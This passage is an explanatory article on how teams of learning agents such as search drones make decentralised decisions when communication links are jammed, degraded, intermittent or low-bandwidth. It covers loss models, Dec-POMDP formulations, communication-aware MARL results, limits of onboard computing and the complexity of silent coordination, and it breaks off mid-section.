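# Decentralised decision making by learning agents when communications are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited

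## What unreliable communication means for a team of learning agents

In robotics and artificial intelligence, decentralised decision making means that several agents each choose their own actions without a central controller. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a drone searching a hillside, a vehicle surveying the seabed or a program guarding part of a computer network. Learning agents get their behaviour from training, and a team of them usually works best when its members can share what they observe and a person can oversee the whole team. Both depend on communication, which is poor in many of the places where people want to use such teams. Armed forces call these conditions denied, degraded, intermittent and limited (DDIL), and mountain rescue teams and oceanographers face most of them too.

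### How a link falls short

A link is a channel from one agent to another, or between an agent and its controller, the person or machine that directs it.

A denied link carries nothing, usually because an opponent is blocking it. In jamming, the plainest case, a transmitter floods the frequencies in use with noise so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that by late 2025 devices that cut the connection between drones and their pilots were everywhere on the front lines in Ukraine. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers and officials to trace how drone makers responded. In 2023 most control links used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Within two years they had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more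 than the jammers along the front could cover. Some drones now unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them instead of using a radio control link.

A degraded link is up but working badly. Rain degrades satellite communication because raindrops scatter and absorb the microwaves that carry it. Jawornicki (2024), in *Information Warfare in the 21st Century*, points out that a warship under a clear sky can suffer from this "rain fade" if it is raining at the ground station on the other end. So a link can degrade for reasons that nothing on board could observe.

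An intermittent link drops out and returns, as when a vehicle passes behind a hill and comes out again. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins) gives the example of a platoon leader who must radio in the platoon's position every minute from an area with patchy coverage. Some reports never arrive, so the commander's picture shows the platoon in the wrong place.

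Communications are limited when a link can carry little data. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres, so underwater vehicles use acoustic modems, which send data as sound. These carry kilobits per second, while a good radio carries megabits. They are also slow to deliver a message, because sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a report from three kilometres away takes about two seconds to arrive. Some radios carry nearly as little data as acoustic modems. Long-range high-frequency radio, which navies keep as a fallback for satellites, carried only 9.6 kilobits per second until recent standards raised the maximum to 240 in favourable conditions, according to Jawornicki.

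Writers disagree about what DDIL stands for. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, a US Army account of an exercise in Colorado, uses "denied, degraded, intermittent or limited". Chan and colleagues end the list with "limited-bandwidth", and AFCEA's *U.S. Military Confronting Challenge of Keeping Soldiers Informed in DDIL Areas* ends it with "low-bandwidth". The second letter varies more. It stands for "disconnected" in the US Department of Defense's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* (2021), although Villasana (2024), in *DISA OCONUS Cloud*, uses "degraded" when describing a defence agency's work under the same strategy. Defense Daily's *Keeping defense operations connected* uses "disrupted" for the first letter. Most of these differences are harmless, but a list that replaces "degraded" with "disconnected" has no clear word for a link that only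 partly works, which agents often have to deal with.

The terms "denied", "degraded", "intermittent" and "limited" also mix causes with symptoms. A receiver may be unable to tell a jammed link from one blocked by a hill. In the Colorado exercise, engineers fitted army vehicles with a device that imitated the effects of jamming. Feeney describes how soldiers who lost a network had to work out quickly whether the cause was a broken cable, a hardware fault or an attack. A software agent has the same problem but less information, because it can directly measure only which of the messages it expected have arrived.

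The loss rate is the share of messages sent on a link that never arrive. An outage is an unbroken period in which no message gets through. Two links can have the same loss rate but outages of very different lengths. Suppose an agent sends one message a second. A link that drops every other message and a link that works for a minute and then fails for a minute both have a loss rate of one half. On the first, the receiver's information is never more than about two seconds old, while on the second it can be a minute old. Statistical models of loss exist largely to capture this difference.

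### Teammates and the controller

For example, a team of four drones and one operator might be searching for a missing walker in hill country. Each drone broadcasts its position and findings once a second to the other three drones and the operator, who can send orders back. There are twelve links among the drones, since each has three teammates to reach and a message may get through in one direction but fail in the other. Each drone also has a link to the operator and a link back.

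The two kinds of link can fail separately. A ridge between the drones and the operator may block all orders but leave the four drones in contact with one another. Drones in four separate gullies may each reach the operator by satellite but have no direct contact with one another. The fibre-optic drones in Ukraine are an extreme case, because the cable protects the link to the pilot but connects one drone to another only if the pilot's station relays messages.

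Which failure matters depends on the decision a drone has to make.

| Decision | What the drone needs to know | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| When to turn for home on a low battery | Its own charge and position | The drone itself |
| Which strip of ground to search next | Which strips the others have covered or begun | Teammates |
| How to keep clear of another drone | Where that drone is and which way it is heading | Teammates |
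| Whether to finish a departing drone's strip | That the drone is leaving, and how far it got | Teammates |
| Whether a warm shape on camera is the walker | A person's judgement of the picture | Operator |
| Whether to move the search to the next valley | New information from outside, and permission | Operator |
| Whether to stop at once | For instance, that a rescue helicopter is on its way | Operator |

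Losing contact with teammates damages coordination, and the damage mostly grows with time. At ten metres per second, a drone that has been silent for ten seconds could be anywhere within a hundred metres of its last reported position. Two drones may search the same strip while another goes unsearched. Estimation can repair some of this damage. For the silent platoon, Chan and colleagues suggest a machine-learning model that estimates the platoon's likely position from its last known position and probable movements. A drone can estimate its teammates' positions in a similar way.

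Losing contact with the controller is different because it takes away instruction, correction and the order to stop. A drone can't safely estimate any of these, because it receives the same silence whether the operator is content or trying to recall the team. Ukraine's jam-resistant drones, for example, lock onto the image of a target in their cameras and, Pavlov and Hunder write, can keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. Ukraine's position is that a human must make any decision to strike. With this system, the human makes that decision before the link drops and can't reach the drone to reverse it afterwards.

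Chan and colleagues conclude that before a planned disconnection, such as a drone flying beyond line of sight, commanders need to delegate authority to the unit that will be disconnected. They also observe that restoring command to an acceptable level may not require restoring the whole network. That seems true of the search team too, because a link that can carry little more than the word "stop" would still cover the last row of the table.

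### Policies, and a model of the team's problem

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains that network by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment, which is considerably harder than training one. Each agent's teammates are also learning, so the situation it is adapting to keeps changing, and the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each drone chooses among five moves, four drones have 625 combinations and ten have nearly ten million.

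The standard mathematical model of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole situation. "Markov" means that the present state and the agents' actions are enough to fix the odds of what happens next, with no need to know the past. In the notation of Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Dec-POMDP is a list of eight things,

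$$([n], \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, r, \gamma, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}),$$

which for the search team come out as follows:

- $[n] = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents, here the four drones.
- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states. One state fixes everything relevant: where each drone is, its battery charge, the ground already searched, and where the walker is.
- $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_n$ is the set of joint actions, one action from each drone.
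- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- $r(x, a)$ is the reward for taking joint action $a$ in state $x$. The whole team shares it.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later.
- $\mathcal{Z} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_n$ is the set of joint observations. Each drone receives only its own part: its camera picture, position and battery reading.
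- $\mathcal{O}$ gives the probability of each joint observation.

At every time step each drone picks an action, the state changes, the team collects its reward, and each drone gets a new private observation. The aim is a joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of discounted reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(x_t, a_t)\right].$$

A single observation gives little information about where the walker might be, so in practice a policy needs some memory of earlier ones. Santos and colleagues use recurrent layers for this memory, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. Some definitions differ between papers. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025), for instance, gives each agent its own reward.

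The basic list has no separate entry for messages, and researchers who care about bad links add one. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), $m^{ji}$ is the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, and a switch $\iota^{ji}$ is 1 if the link works and 0 if it fails. Agent $i$ then receives the set

$$M^i = \{\iota^{ji} m^{ji}\}_{j \neq i},$$

in which every lost message has turned into a zero. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) the working links form a graph whose edges can change from moment to moment, much as they would for drones moving among hills. *VIL2C* (2025) has messages arriving after a random delay, which is closer to the underwater case.

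### Training together, acting apart

With centralised execution, the team's policy takes in everybody's observations and produces everybody's actions. Nothing that anyone has seen goes to waste, but every observation has to arrive. With decentralised execution, each agent has its own policy $\pi_i$ and feeds it only its own observations:

$$a_i = \pi_i(z_i) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Here $z_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_i$ is the action it takes. This version needs no link between teammates at all.

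The most popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the computer has everyone's observations and there is no radio to fail, so the algorithm may as well use all of it. One common method, MAPPO, trains a second network called a critic alongside the policies. The critic has access to the whole team's information and estimates how well things are going, which gives each policy a much better signal to learn from. After training, engineers discard the critic. Another method, QMIX, has each agent learn a score $Q_i$ for its own possible actions, and combines these during training into a team score $Q_{tot}$ under the constraint

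$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0.$$

Raising one drone's score can then never lower the team's, so each drone can take its own highest-scoring action in flight without communicating with the others.

There are two difficulties with the argument that CTDE solves the problem because its agents never need to hear from each other and so are unaffected when the link goes down.

Many policies trained with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE) still use messages when they run. The policy in *Communication-Constrained Priors*, $\pi^i(\cdot \mid o^i, M^i)$, chooses an action from the agent's own observation $o^i$ and the messages $M^i$ received from teammates. The policies in *VIL2C* do the same. The CTDE label still fits because a message that has arrived counts as the agent's own information, but an outage removes some of the input the network was trained to use.

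A policy that reads no messages gives up useful information whenever the link works. Santos and colleagues compared such policies with ones that use teammates' observations in small simulated tasks. In one task, HearSee, two agents have to reach a landmark on a flat map. The "Hear" agent observes the landmark's position but not its own, while the "See" agent observes both agents' positions but not the landmark. For each test, the experimenters drew a probability between 0 and 1 that an agent would receive its teammate's observation at a given step. Using QMIX, agents that relied only on their own observations averaged a return of −62.2, where higher is better. Agents trained on everyone's observations, with zeros replacing any that were missing during the test, did slightly worse, at −67.4. The team's own method, MARO, which replaces each missing observation with a prediction, reached −28.8.

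The middle figure is probably the most instructive, because those agents received more information than the first group but performed worse. Their training never included gaps in communication, and the zeros that filled those gaps could also be valid map coordinates, so the network could not reliably tell a silent teammate from one in the middle of the map. The pattern extended beyond HearSee, as the zero-filled policy with QMIX had a lower average than the policy that ignored teammates in five of the six tasks.

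HearSee was built to make sharing matter, though, and the value of messages varied a lot between tasks. In SpeakerListener, QMIX agents using only their own observations scored −24.9, as well as any other method in the comparison. In a food-gathering task they scored 0.55 and MARO only 0.44, so the predicted observations were worse than none. Santos and colleagues also left out several standard benchmarks because sharing observations brought no advantage there, even over a perfect link.

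All of this concerns the links between teammates. The eight-part definition of a Dec-POMDP does not include an operator. A designer can add orders to the drones' observations and reward the drones for obeying them. Training may well produce drones that obey every order they receive, but even those drones will keep flying if the order to stop never reaches them.

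## Describing the links and the onboard computing

An order to stop may fail to reach a drone, and how often this happens and for how long depend on the link that carries the order. Engineers need a description of each link before they can train a team of drones to cope with link failures or judge whether the team is ready to fly. They also need a description of the onboard computers, because a drone that gets its decisions from a model in a distant data centre can't receive them when the link is down.

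### Causes, detection and planned silence

Chan and colleagues attribute broken military links to adversarial, environmental and technical causes. They add policy as a fourth, because rules about sharing information can keep two units from communicating directly even when their radios work.

How a link disruption should be described depends on its cause. Hills don't move, so a map can be used to predict where they will block a signal. Rain and interference vary by chance, and probabilities describe them reasonably well. An opponent can choose when to start jamming, perhaps just as the drones converge on one spot, so a probability averaged over many flights will understate the danger. For jamming, it is safer to specify the longest outage the team has to survive and assume that it starts at the worst moment.

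Radios can often get round jamming by hopping between frequencies or sending messages by another route, so Chan and colleagues call its impact reversible. They call the destruction of a relay station irreversible, because recovery takes new equipment or an entirely new route. They also suggest that carrying on disconnected may be the right response to a short break, since every remedy has drawbacks.

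An agent has to notice an outage before it can respond. Chan and colleagues observe that soldiers frequently don't realise that something is interfering with their radios. Monitoring software can watch for sudden changes in latency (the time a message takes to arrive), loss rate and throughput (the amount of data getting through). Recognising a deliberate attack also requires specialised intrusion detection.

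The simplest way for a drone to monitor its links is to count missing messages. This works only if teammates send something at regular intervals even when they have nothing to report, since otherwise silence is normal. Numbering the messages also helps, because a jump from 41 to 45 means that three went missing. A drone can't tell whether its own messages are arriving unless its teammates' broadcasts include the number of the last message they received from it.

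The number of messages in a row that a drone should miss before declaring an outage depends on how many the link normally loses. Suppose a link carries one message a second and loses one in ten at random. A drone that declares an outage after three missing messages in a row will raise about three false alarms an hour. Waiting for five cuts this to about one false alarm every 31 hours, but the drone reacts two seconds later. On a link that loses nine messages in ten, runs of five missing messages are common even without an outage. There the drone would have to miss 44 in a row before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 1%.

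Some silences are planned, such as when a unit cuts its connections to stay hidden or a drone flies behind a mountain. In Chan and colleagues' account, the drone should already know what path to fly and what to do until it reappears. The operator learns nothing from silence during the planned period, but has cause for concern if a drone due back in contact at 10:20 is still silent at 10:25. A good description therefore lists planned silences separately, with their start and end times, and uses statistics only for unplanned ones.

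Armed forces also prepare an ordered list of channels, called a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency). When one channel becomes unusable, the unit moves to the next. Each channel needs its own description, because a replacement may carry far less data than the original. Both ends also have to switch, because if a drone moves to the alternate channel while the operator is still listening on the primary, the switch itself causes an outage.

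### Independent and bursty loss

The simplest statistical model treats every message as a separate toss of a weighted coin. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, use it as their standard test condition. Digital radios send data in packets, each with a short code that lets the receiver check for errors, and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check. A message that fits in one packet therefore arrives intact or not at all. In terms of the switch $\iota^{ji}$, which is 0 when a message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ is lost, independent loss at time step $t$ means

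$$\Pr(\iota_t^{ji} = 0) = \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss rate, with no influence from earlier steps or other links.

Radios often resend a packet that gets no acknowledgement, so $\ell$ should be the loss rate that remains after resending. If each attempt fails with probability $q$ and a step has time for $r$ attempts, then $\ell = q^r$. With $q = 0.7$ and three attempts, the loss rate falls to 34%. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent acting in real time has time for only a few attempts before it must choose its next action. Underwater, there may not be time for a second attempt. A vehicle three kilometres from its teammate waits about four seconds for an acknowledgement, and a policy that acts once a second takes four actions in that time.

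Under independent loss, an outage that has begun continues with probability $\ell$ at each step. If $L$ is its length in steps, then

$$\Pr(L \geq k) = \ell^{\,k-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{1}{1-\ell}.$$

Hu and colleagues' default loss rate is 90%, which gives a mean outage of 10 steps. About 14% of outages last 20 steps or more, since $0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$.

Real losses often come in bursts, because whatever blocks one message is usually still there when the next one follows. The standard model of this is the Gilbert–Elliott model, named after two Bell Labs researchers who developed it in the early 1960s. The link is always in one of two states, good or bad. At each step it moves from good to bad with probability $b$ and from bad to good with probability $g$. In the simplest version, every message gets through in the good state and none does in the bad state, so the loss rate is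 the share of time the link spends in the bad state:

$$\ell = \frac{b}{b+g}, \qquad \Pr(L \geq k) = (1-g)^{k-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{1}{g}.$$

A fuller version gives each state its own chance of losing a message, for links that are merely worse in the bad state.

A link with $g = 0.02$ and $b = 0.18$ has a loss rate of $0.18/0.20$, or 90%, the same as the independent link, but its outages are very different.

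| | Independent loss | Two-state bursty loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outages per 1,000 steps | 90 | 18 |
| Mean outage | 10 steps | 50 steps |
| Outages of 20 steps or more | 14% | 68% |
| Outages of 100 steps or more | 0.003% | 14% |
| Chance, at a random moment, that the last 20 messages all failed | 12% | 61% |

If the search drones send one message a second and fly at ten metres per second, a drone can travel 100 metres during a typical outage on the independent link and 500 metres on the bursty one. A method that extrapolates a teammate's last known course might well cope with 100 metres, but over 500 metres the teammate has probably turned at the end of a strip, perhaps more than once. Besides the average loss rate, a link specification therefore has to include the lengths of the outages, and preferably their full distribution, because a rare outage of 100 steps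 may do more harm than dozens of short ones.

Engineers can estimate $g$ from a log that records, step by step, whether each message arrived. They divide the number of recoveries by the number of steps the link spent in the bad state. A log that stores only the daily average lacks this information. When outages are long, estimating their mean length also takes a long log. A thousand steps on the bursty link contain only about 18 outages, so the estimate of their mean length is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

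The two-state model assumes that the chance of recovery at the next step does not depend on how long the outage has lasted. This is wrong for a drone crossing behind a ridge at constant speed, because it gets closer to regaining contact every second. Models with more states can represent such cases.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* uses a relative of the two-state model, with one lossless state and several lossy ones. Its results show how easily a test can miss the effect of bursts. The experimenters trained agents on a perfect link and tested them in a simulated game called Simple_Tag. The agents averaged 75.9 on a perfect link, 54.4 under the heaviest bursty loss and 1.5 under the heaviest distance-dependent loss. The standard deviation was 65 even on the perfect link, so only the drop to 1.5 means much. The paper suggests that the bad states may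 have been too short to disrupt the moments that mattered, and that games of only 25 steps may have hidden the effects. Short games seem likely to hide them in other tests too. A 25-step game is half as long as the mean outage on the bursty link in the table, so few games would show a team losing contact, drifting apart and then recovering.

### Distance, terrain, delay and message size

Chance is only part of the story when a link gets worse as agents move apart. *Communication-Constrained Priors* covers this with a general rule,

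$$\iota^{ij} = f_\theta(s^{ij}),$$

where $s^{ij}$ is the part of the state that matters to agents $i$ and $j$, such as their positions, and $\theta$ describes the environment. Engineers can write $f_\theta$ by hand or train a classifier on examples of links that worked and links that failed. In its simplest form the rule is a cut-off distance, as in the paper's own tests, where the shortest cut-off gave the heaviest loss.

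A smoother version lets the loss rate rise with the distance $d$:

$$\ell(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - d_0)/w}}.$$

Half of all messages fail at distance $d_0$, and $w$ sets how gradually the link fades. With $d_0$ at 2,000 metres and $w$ at 200, the link loses about 8% of messages at 1,500 metres and 92% at 2,500. For the search team, engineers would also check a terrain map and set the loss rate to 1 whenever a hill stands between two drones, so the drones' own movements would change the quality of their links.

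Terrain also makes links fail together. A drone that drops into a gully may lose contact with all three teammates at once. If each of its three incoming links loses 10% of messages independently, all three fail together in one step in a thousand, but if the same gully wall causes every loss, they fail together in one step in ten. Each link has the same loss rate in both cases, so measuring the links separately would not reveal the difference. Hu and colleagues' default model assumes that links fail independently, which is convenient for experiments but underestimates how often a drone will lose contact with all its teammates.

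A description of the links also needs a distribution for delay. If a message from agent $j$ takes $D$ steps to arrive, the report that agent $i$ receives at time $t$ describes the world at time $t - D$. When $D$ varies, messages can arrive out of order, so each needs a timestamp. Without one, a drone may replace a newer position with an older one. A long enough delay amounts to a loss. If a drone needs to know within three seconds that a teammate has turned towards it, any message that takes longer counts as missing for that purpose, even if the radio logs it as delivered.

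The last condition is a cap on message size, usually written as a number of bits per agent per step. Suppose four underwater vehicles take turns on an acoustic channel that carries 1,000 bits a second, so each gets an average of 250. A position in three coordinates and a timestamp, at 32 bits a number, take up 128 bits and fit easily. A photograph of 100 kilobytes would occupy the whole channel for more than 13 minutes. Learned messages can be compact. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a message consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, or 160 bits, plus a few more for the agent's last action.

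Researchers have often studied these conditions one at a time. *Communication-Constrained Priors* notes that much of the work on limited bandwidth assumes messages are never lost or delayed. The assumption matters because compression removes the repetition that lets a receiver recover from a missing message. A team that has learned to send one short, essential message instead of ten overlapping ones may do worse when that message is lost.

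### The communication matrix

Santos and colleagues represent a team's links with a matrix, $C$, which they add to the eight parts of a Dec-POMDP to form what they call a hybrid POMDP. $C$ is an $n \times n$ matrix whose entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s observation at a given time step. Execution is fully decentralised when $C$ is the identity matrix and fully centralised when every entry is one.

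For the search team, imagine that three drones are in the open, while a fourth is partly behind a ridge and transmitting at low power to save its battery:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 & 0.95 & 0.3 \\ 0.95 & 1 & 0.95 & 0.3 \\ 0.95 & 0.95 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows what one drone receives. The fourth drone receives 60% of its teammates' observations, but they receive only 30% of its observations, so it has more information about the team's plans than the team has about its findings.

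Nobody knows the matrix exactly before a flight. Santos and colleagues therefore assume that the agents will meet a matrix drawn from an unknown distribution $\mu$, and they measure a joint policy $\pi$ by its average performance over that distribution:

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \mu}\left[J(\pi; C)\right].$$

The main experiments on the prediction method MARO gave every link in a team the same probability of carrying a message, drawn evenly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode. Other experiments used probabilities that differed between the two directions of a link, or that changed every five steps. On a task in which two pairs of agents have to cover landmarks, MARO, trained with MAPPO, returned −827.4 in the main setting, −823.9 with unequal directions and −813.0 with changing probabilities. The similar returns are reassuring about uneven links, but the probabilities averaged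 one half in all three settings, so none was harsher overall than the others. All the agents also shared their observations at the first step of every episode, which gave the predictions an accurate starting point that a team launching into jamming would not have.

The matrix does not show whether losses come in bursts. Both of the 90%-loss links in the earlier comparison have the entry $p_{ij} = 0.1$, although one has outages five times as long. To represent bursts, a designer can add each link's good or bad condition to the state of the environment and let the entries of $C$ depend on it. Like the basic Dec-POMDP, the matrix also leaves out the operator. A designer can add a row for what the operator receives from each drone and a column for what each drone receives from the operator, including the chance that an order to stop gets through.

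### Onboard and remote computing

Networks trained by MARL are often small. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments use hidden layers 256 units wide, which a modest onboard computer can run. General-purpose models, such as language models and vision-language models (which take in images as well as text), are far larger. They are attractive because they may handle situations that nobody thought to include in a drone's training.

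During an outage, a drone with a small policy on board loses some of the policy's inputs, while a drone that relies on a remote model loses access to its policy and can do only what engineers have arranged for it to do without one.

Carrying the model on board would remedy this, but drones have little room for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies processing speed as the main constraint and working memory as another. Chips small enough to fit on a drone perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations per second than data-centre hardware. A model with $N$ billion weights stored at $k$ bits each needs about $Nk/8$ gigabytes of memory. Engineers often reduce the weights from 16 bits to 4, a step called quantisation, which shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from 54 gigabytes to 13.5.

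Power is limited as well. According to *Cloud to Edge* (2026), small computing boards use 5 to 25 watts, while a data-centre processor can use 300 to 380, and drone batteries store 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram. A drone that has a 100-watt-hour battery and uses 200 watts to fly can stay in the air for half an hour. Adding a 25-watt board would shorten the flight by a little over three minutes. A 350-watt processor would cut the flight to 11 minutes, even if the drone could lift the extra weight. The smallest drones can't supply even 25 watts. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* describes aircraft about ten centimetres across that weigh a few tens of grams and have a few watts of total power and a few megabytes of memory.

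*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that AI models for military drones trade speed against capability, and that no intermediate size offers enough of both. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions that a battlefield demands. Large models can make such decisions, but they haven't proved reliable in changing conditions, are too slow for many fast tasks, and need heavier, more expensive chips that use more power. GovAI therefore expects armed forces to introduce sophisticated autonomy first through remote computing and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones use simpler systems.

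GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes that current hardware limits persist and that models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate. It covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model, and GovAI says that models will also need to become faster and better at drone tasks to be useful in operations. Access may be another obstacle, because the leading American companies keep their models' weights private, so drone makers can't install those models on their own hardware. GovAI judges that the best models with public weights come from China.

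### What small computers can run now

Some boards can run useful models. GovAI describes NVIDIA's Jetson boards as the most widely fielded. NVIDIA suggests the small Gemma 4 E4B for the Jetson Orin Nano and models such as Qwen3.8-27B for its larger AGX boards. These are the vendor's own recommendations, and independent measurements on small boards are less encouraging.

Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one question, a search-and-rescue aircraft is near an airport in a strengthening crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and 30% of its battery in reserve. The right answer is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the search pattern, because climbing to 180 metres would break the height limit. Each question has seven options, so random guessing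 would score 14%. Always choosing the letter that is most often correct would score 25%.

The best model they ran, H2O Lightning 4B, scored 77.65% on a desktop Mac. It belongs to a class called structured decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The benchmark's creators had earlier recorded 83.55% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights, under somewhat different scoring rules. So on this test, a model nearly sixty times smaller came within six percentage points. That is a strong result for onboard computing, although choosing from a list is easier than coming up with the options.

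Getting the models to run on a drone-sized computer was much harder. The team tried to move four structured decision models onto a Qualcomm RB3 board with about 5.25 gibibytes of usable memory. Three never got as far as answering questions. H2O Lightning did, but the probabilities it produced failed the team's first check against the original model. Total memory was only one obstacle. The board's software didn't support some of the operations the models use, the numbers drifted when the team converted the models to another format, and a program could claim only a limited amount of memory in one block. An estimate based on memory alone, such as GovAI's, may therefore be too early for any particular board.

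Two ordinary language models did run on the RB3, and the one that was more accurate on the Mac was also more accurate on the board. A result from only two models is weak evidence that a desktop computer can be used to choose between candidates. Some answers differed between the machines even though both ran the same model file, so engineers still have to test the exact combination of model, software and board that will fly.

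The board took roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question, during which a drone flying at ten metres per second covers 40 to 170 metres. Michelson and colleagues intend their models for choices such as whether to continue or return to base, while a separate flight controller keeps the aircraft stable. A wait of several seconds may be acceptable for those choices, but it would be far too long for avoiding another drone. In their repeated timing tests, they let the processor cool to 50°C before each round, so a board working continuously on a hot day may be slower.

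Larger models can be slower still. In the simulated flights of *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an 11-billion-weight model completed every mission when it ran in the cloud. On a small onboard processor, it ran short of memory and took an average of 31.4 seconds to respond. A drone at the same speed would fly more than 300 metres in that time.

Engineers can also split a model between the drone and the cloud. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measured a vision-language model that processed images on the drone and ran its remaining stages remotely. Compared with running the whole model on board, the split version used 59% less of the drone's graphics memory and cut computing time by 24%, to about 2.1 seconds. Those times exclude sending data over the network. During an outage, the split version is no better than a fully remote model, because the drone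 can't produce a decision with the image-processing stage alone.

GovAI expects armed forces to combine approaches, and a drone could use a large remote model when the link is up and a small onboard one when it is down. How much the remote model contributes depends on the outages as well as the loss rate. Take the bursty link that works 10% of the time, and suppose that it fails in both directions at once and that a reply takes five steps. If the link is up when the drone sends its request, the chance that it is also up when the reply comes back is

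$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.18 - 0.02)^5 \approx 0.39.$$

A drone that sends requests at arbitrary moments would receive answers to about 4% of them. On such a link, the small onboard model would make almost every decision, so its accuracy and speed would largely determine how well the drone performed.

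## Finding out how much the task depends on communication

A link that loses 90% of its messages can ruin one task and barely affect another. Suppose four drones are searching a hillside for a lost walker. If the operator gives each drone a fixed strip to search before launch, the drones can do most of their work without hearing from one another. If the walker is moving, a sighting by one drone should immediately change where the other three look. Engineers therefore have to measure how much the task depends on communication, as well as how well the link performs.

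A good starting point is to compare two ideal teams. One shares every observation instantly and without loss, and the other never exchanges a message. Each has the best policy possible under its own conditions. The difference between their expected returns is the value of communication:

$$\Delta = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{full}}} J(\pi) \; - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{none}}} J(\pi).$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ contains the joint policies in which each agent may use all agents' observations, and $\Pi_{\text{none}}$ contains those in which each agent uses only its own. The value can't be negative, because agents that receive each other's observations can ignore them.

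The comparison works only if each team uses its best policy. Cutting the link of a team that learned to rely on messages shows how much its policy depends on them, but a different policy might have done better without messages, as in the HearSee game.

In practice, engineers usually have only trained policies, which may not be the best possible. Their estimate of the value of communication will be too low if the sharing team trained badly, and too high if the silent team did. They can still put an upper limit on that value. If a calculation shows that no team could score above 100, and a trained silent team scores 96, then communication is worth at most 4 points.

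### Why the best silent team is hard to find

With full sharing, a planner can treat the team as a single agent. Without sharing, the planner has to write a policy for each agent in advance, giving an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. Suppose each of two agents has two possible observations and three possible actions. Over four steps, an agent can face 15 observation histories, so it has $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, possible policies. The pair has about 200 trillion combinations of policies, and a fifth step raises that to about $4 \times 10^{29}$.

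Cleverer searches avoid checking every combination, but none can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether some joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP earns at least a given expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. They proved that with two or more agents this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). It is therefore at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

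Bernstein and colleagues also conjecture that the worst cases take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The sharing team faces an ordinary single-agent problem with partial observation, which exact algorithms can solve in only exponential time.

Their proof, which turns a tiling puzzle into a team task, suggests where the difficulty comes from. The environment shows each of two agents one square of an enormous grid, and each agent has to name a tile for its square without knowing which square the other received. The agents avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. Because neither knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their joint policy contains a valid tiling of the entire grid. With three or more agents, the problem stays just as hard even when the team's combined observations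 reveal the state exactly. So the difficulty can come entirely from splitting information among agents who can't pool it.

The result concerns exact solutions in the worst case. MARL may still find a good silent policy for a particular search task, and many real tasks have structure that makes them easier. But engineers have no general, computationally practical way to check how far a trained silent team falls short of the best possible one.

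### What a lossy link can't settle

Even an excellent real link differs from the perfect link assumed in the definition of $\Delta$. A message sent over a perfect link gives the team common knowledge, which is stronger than everyone knowing the same fact.

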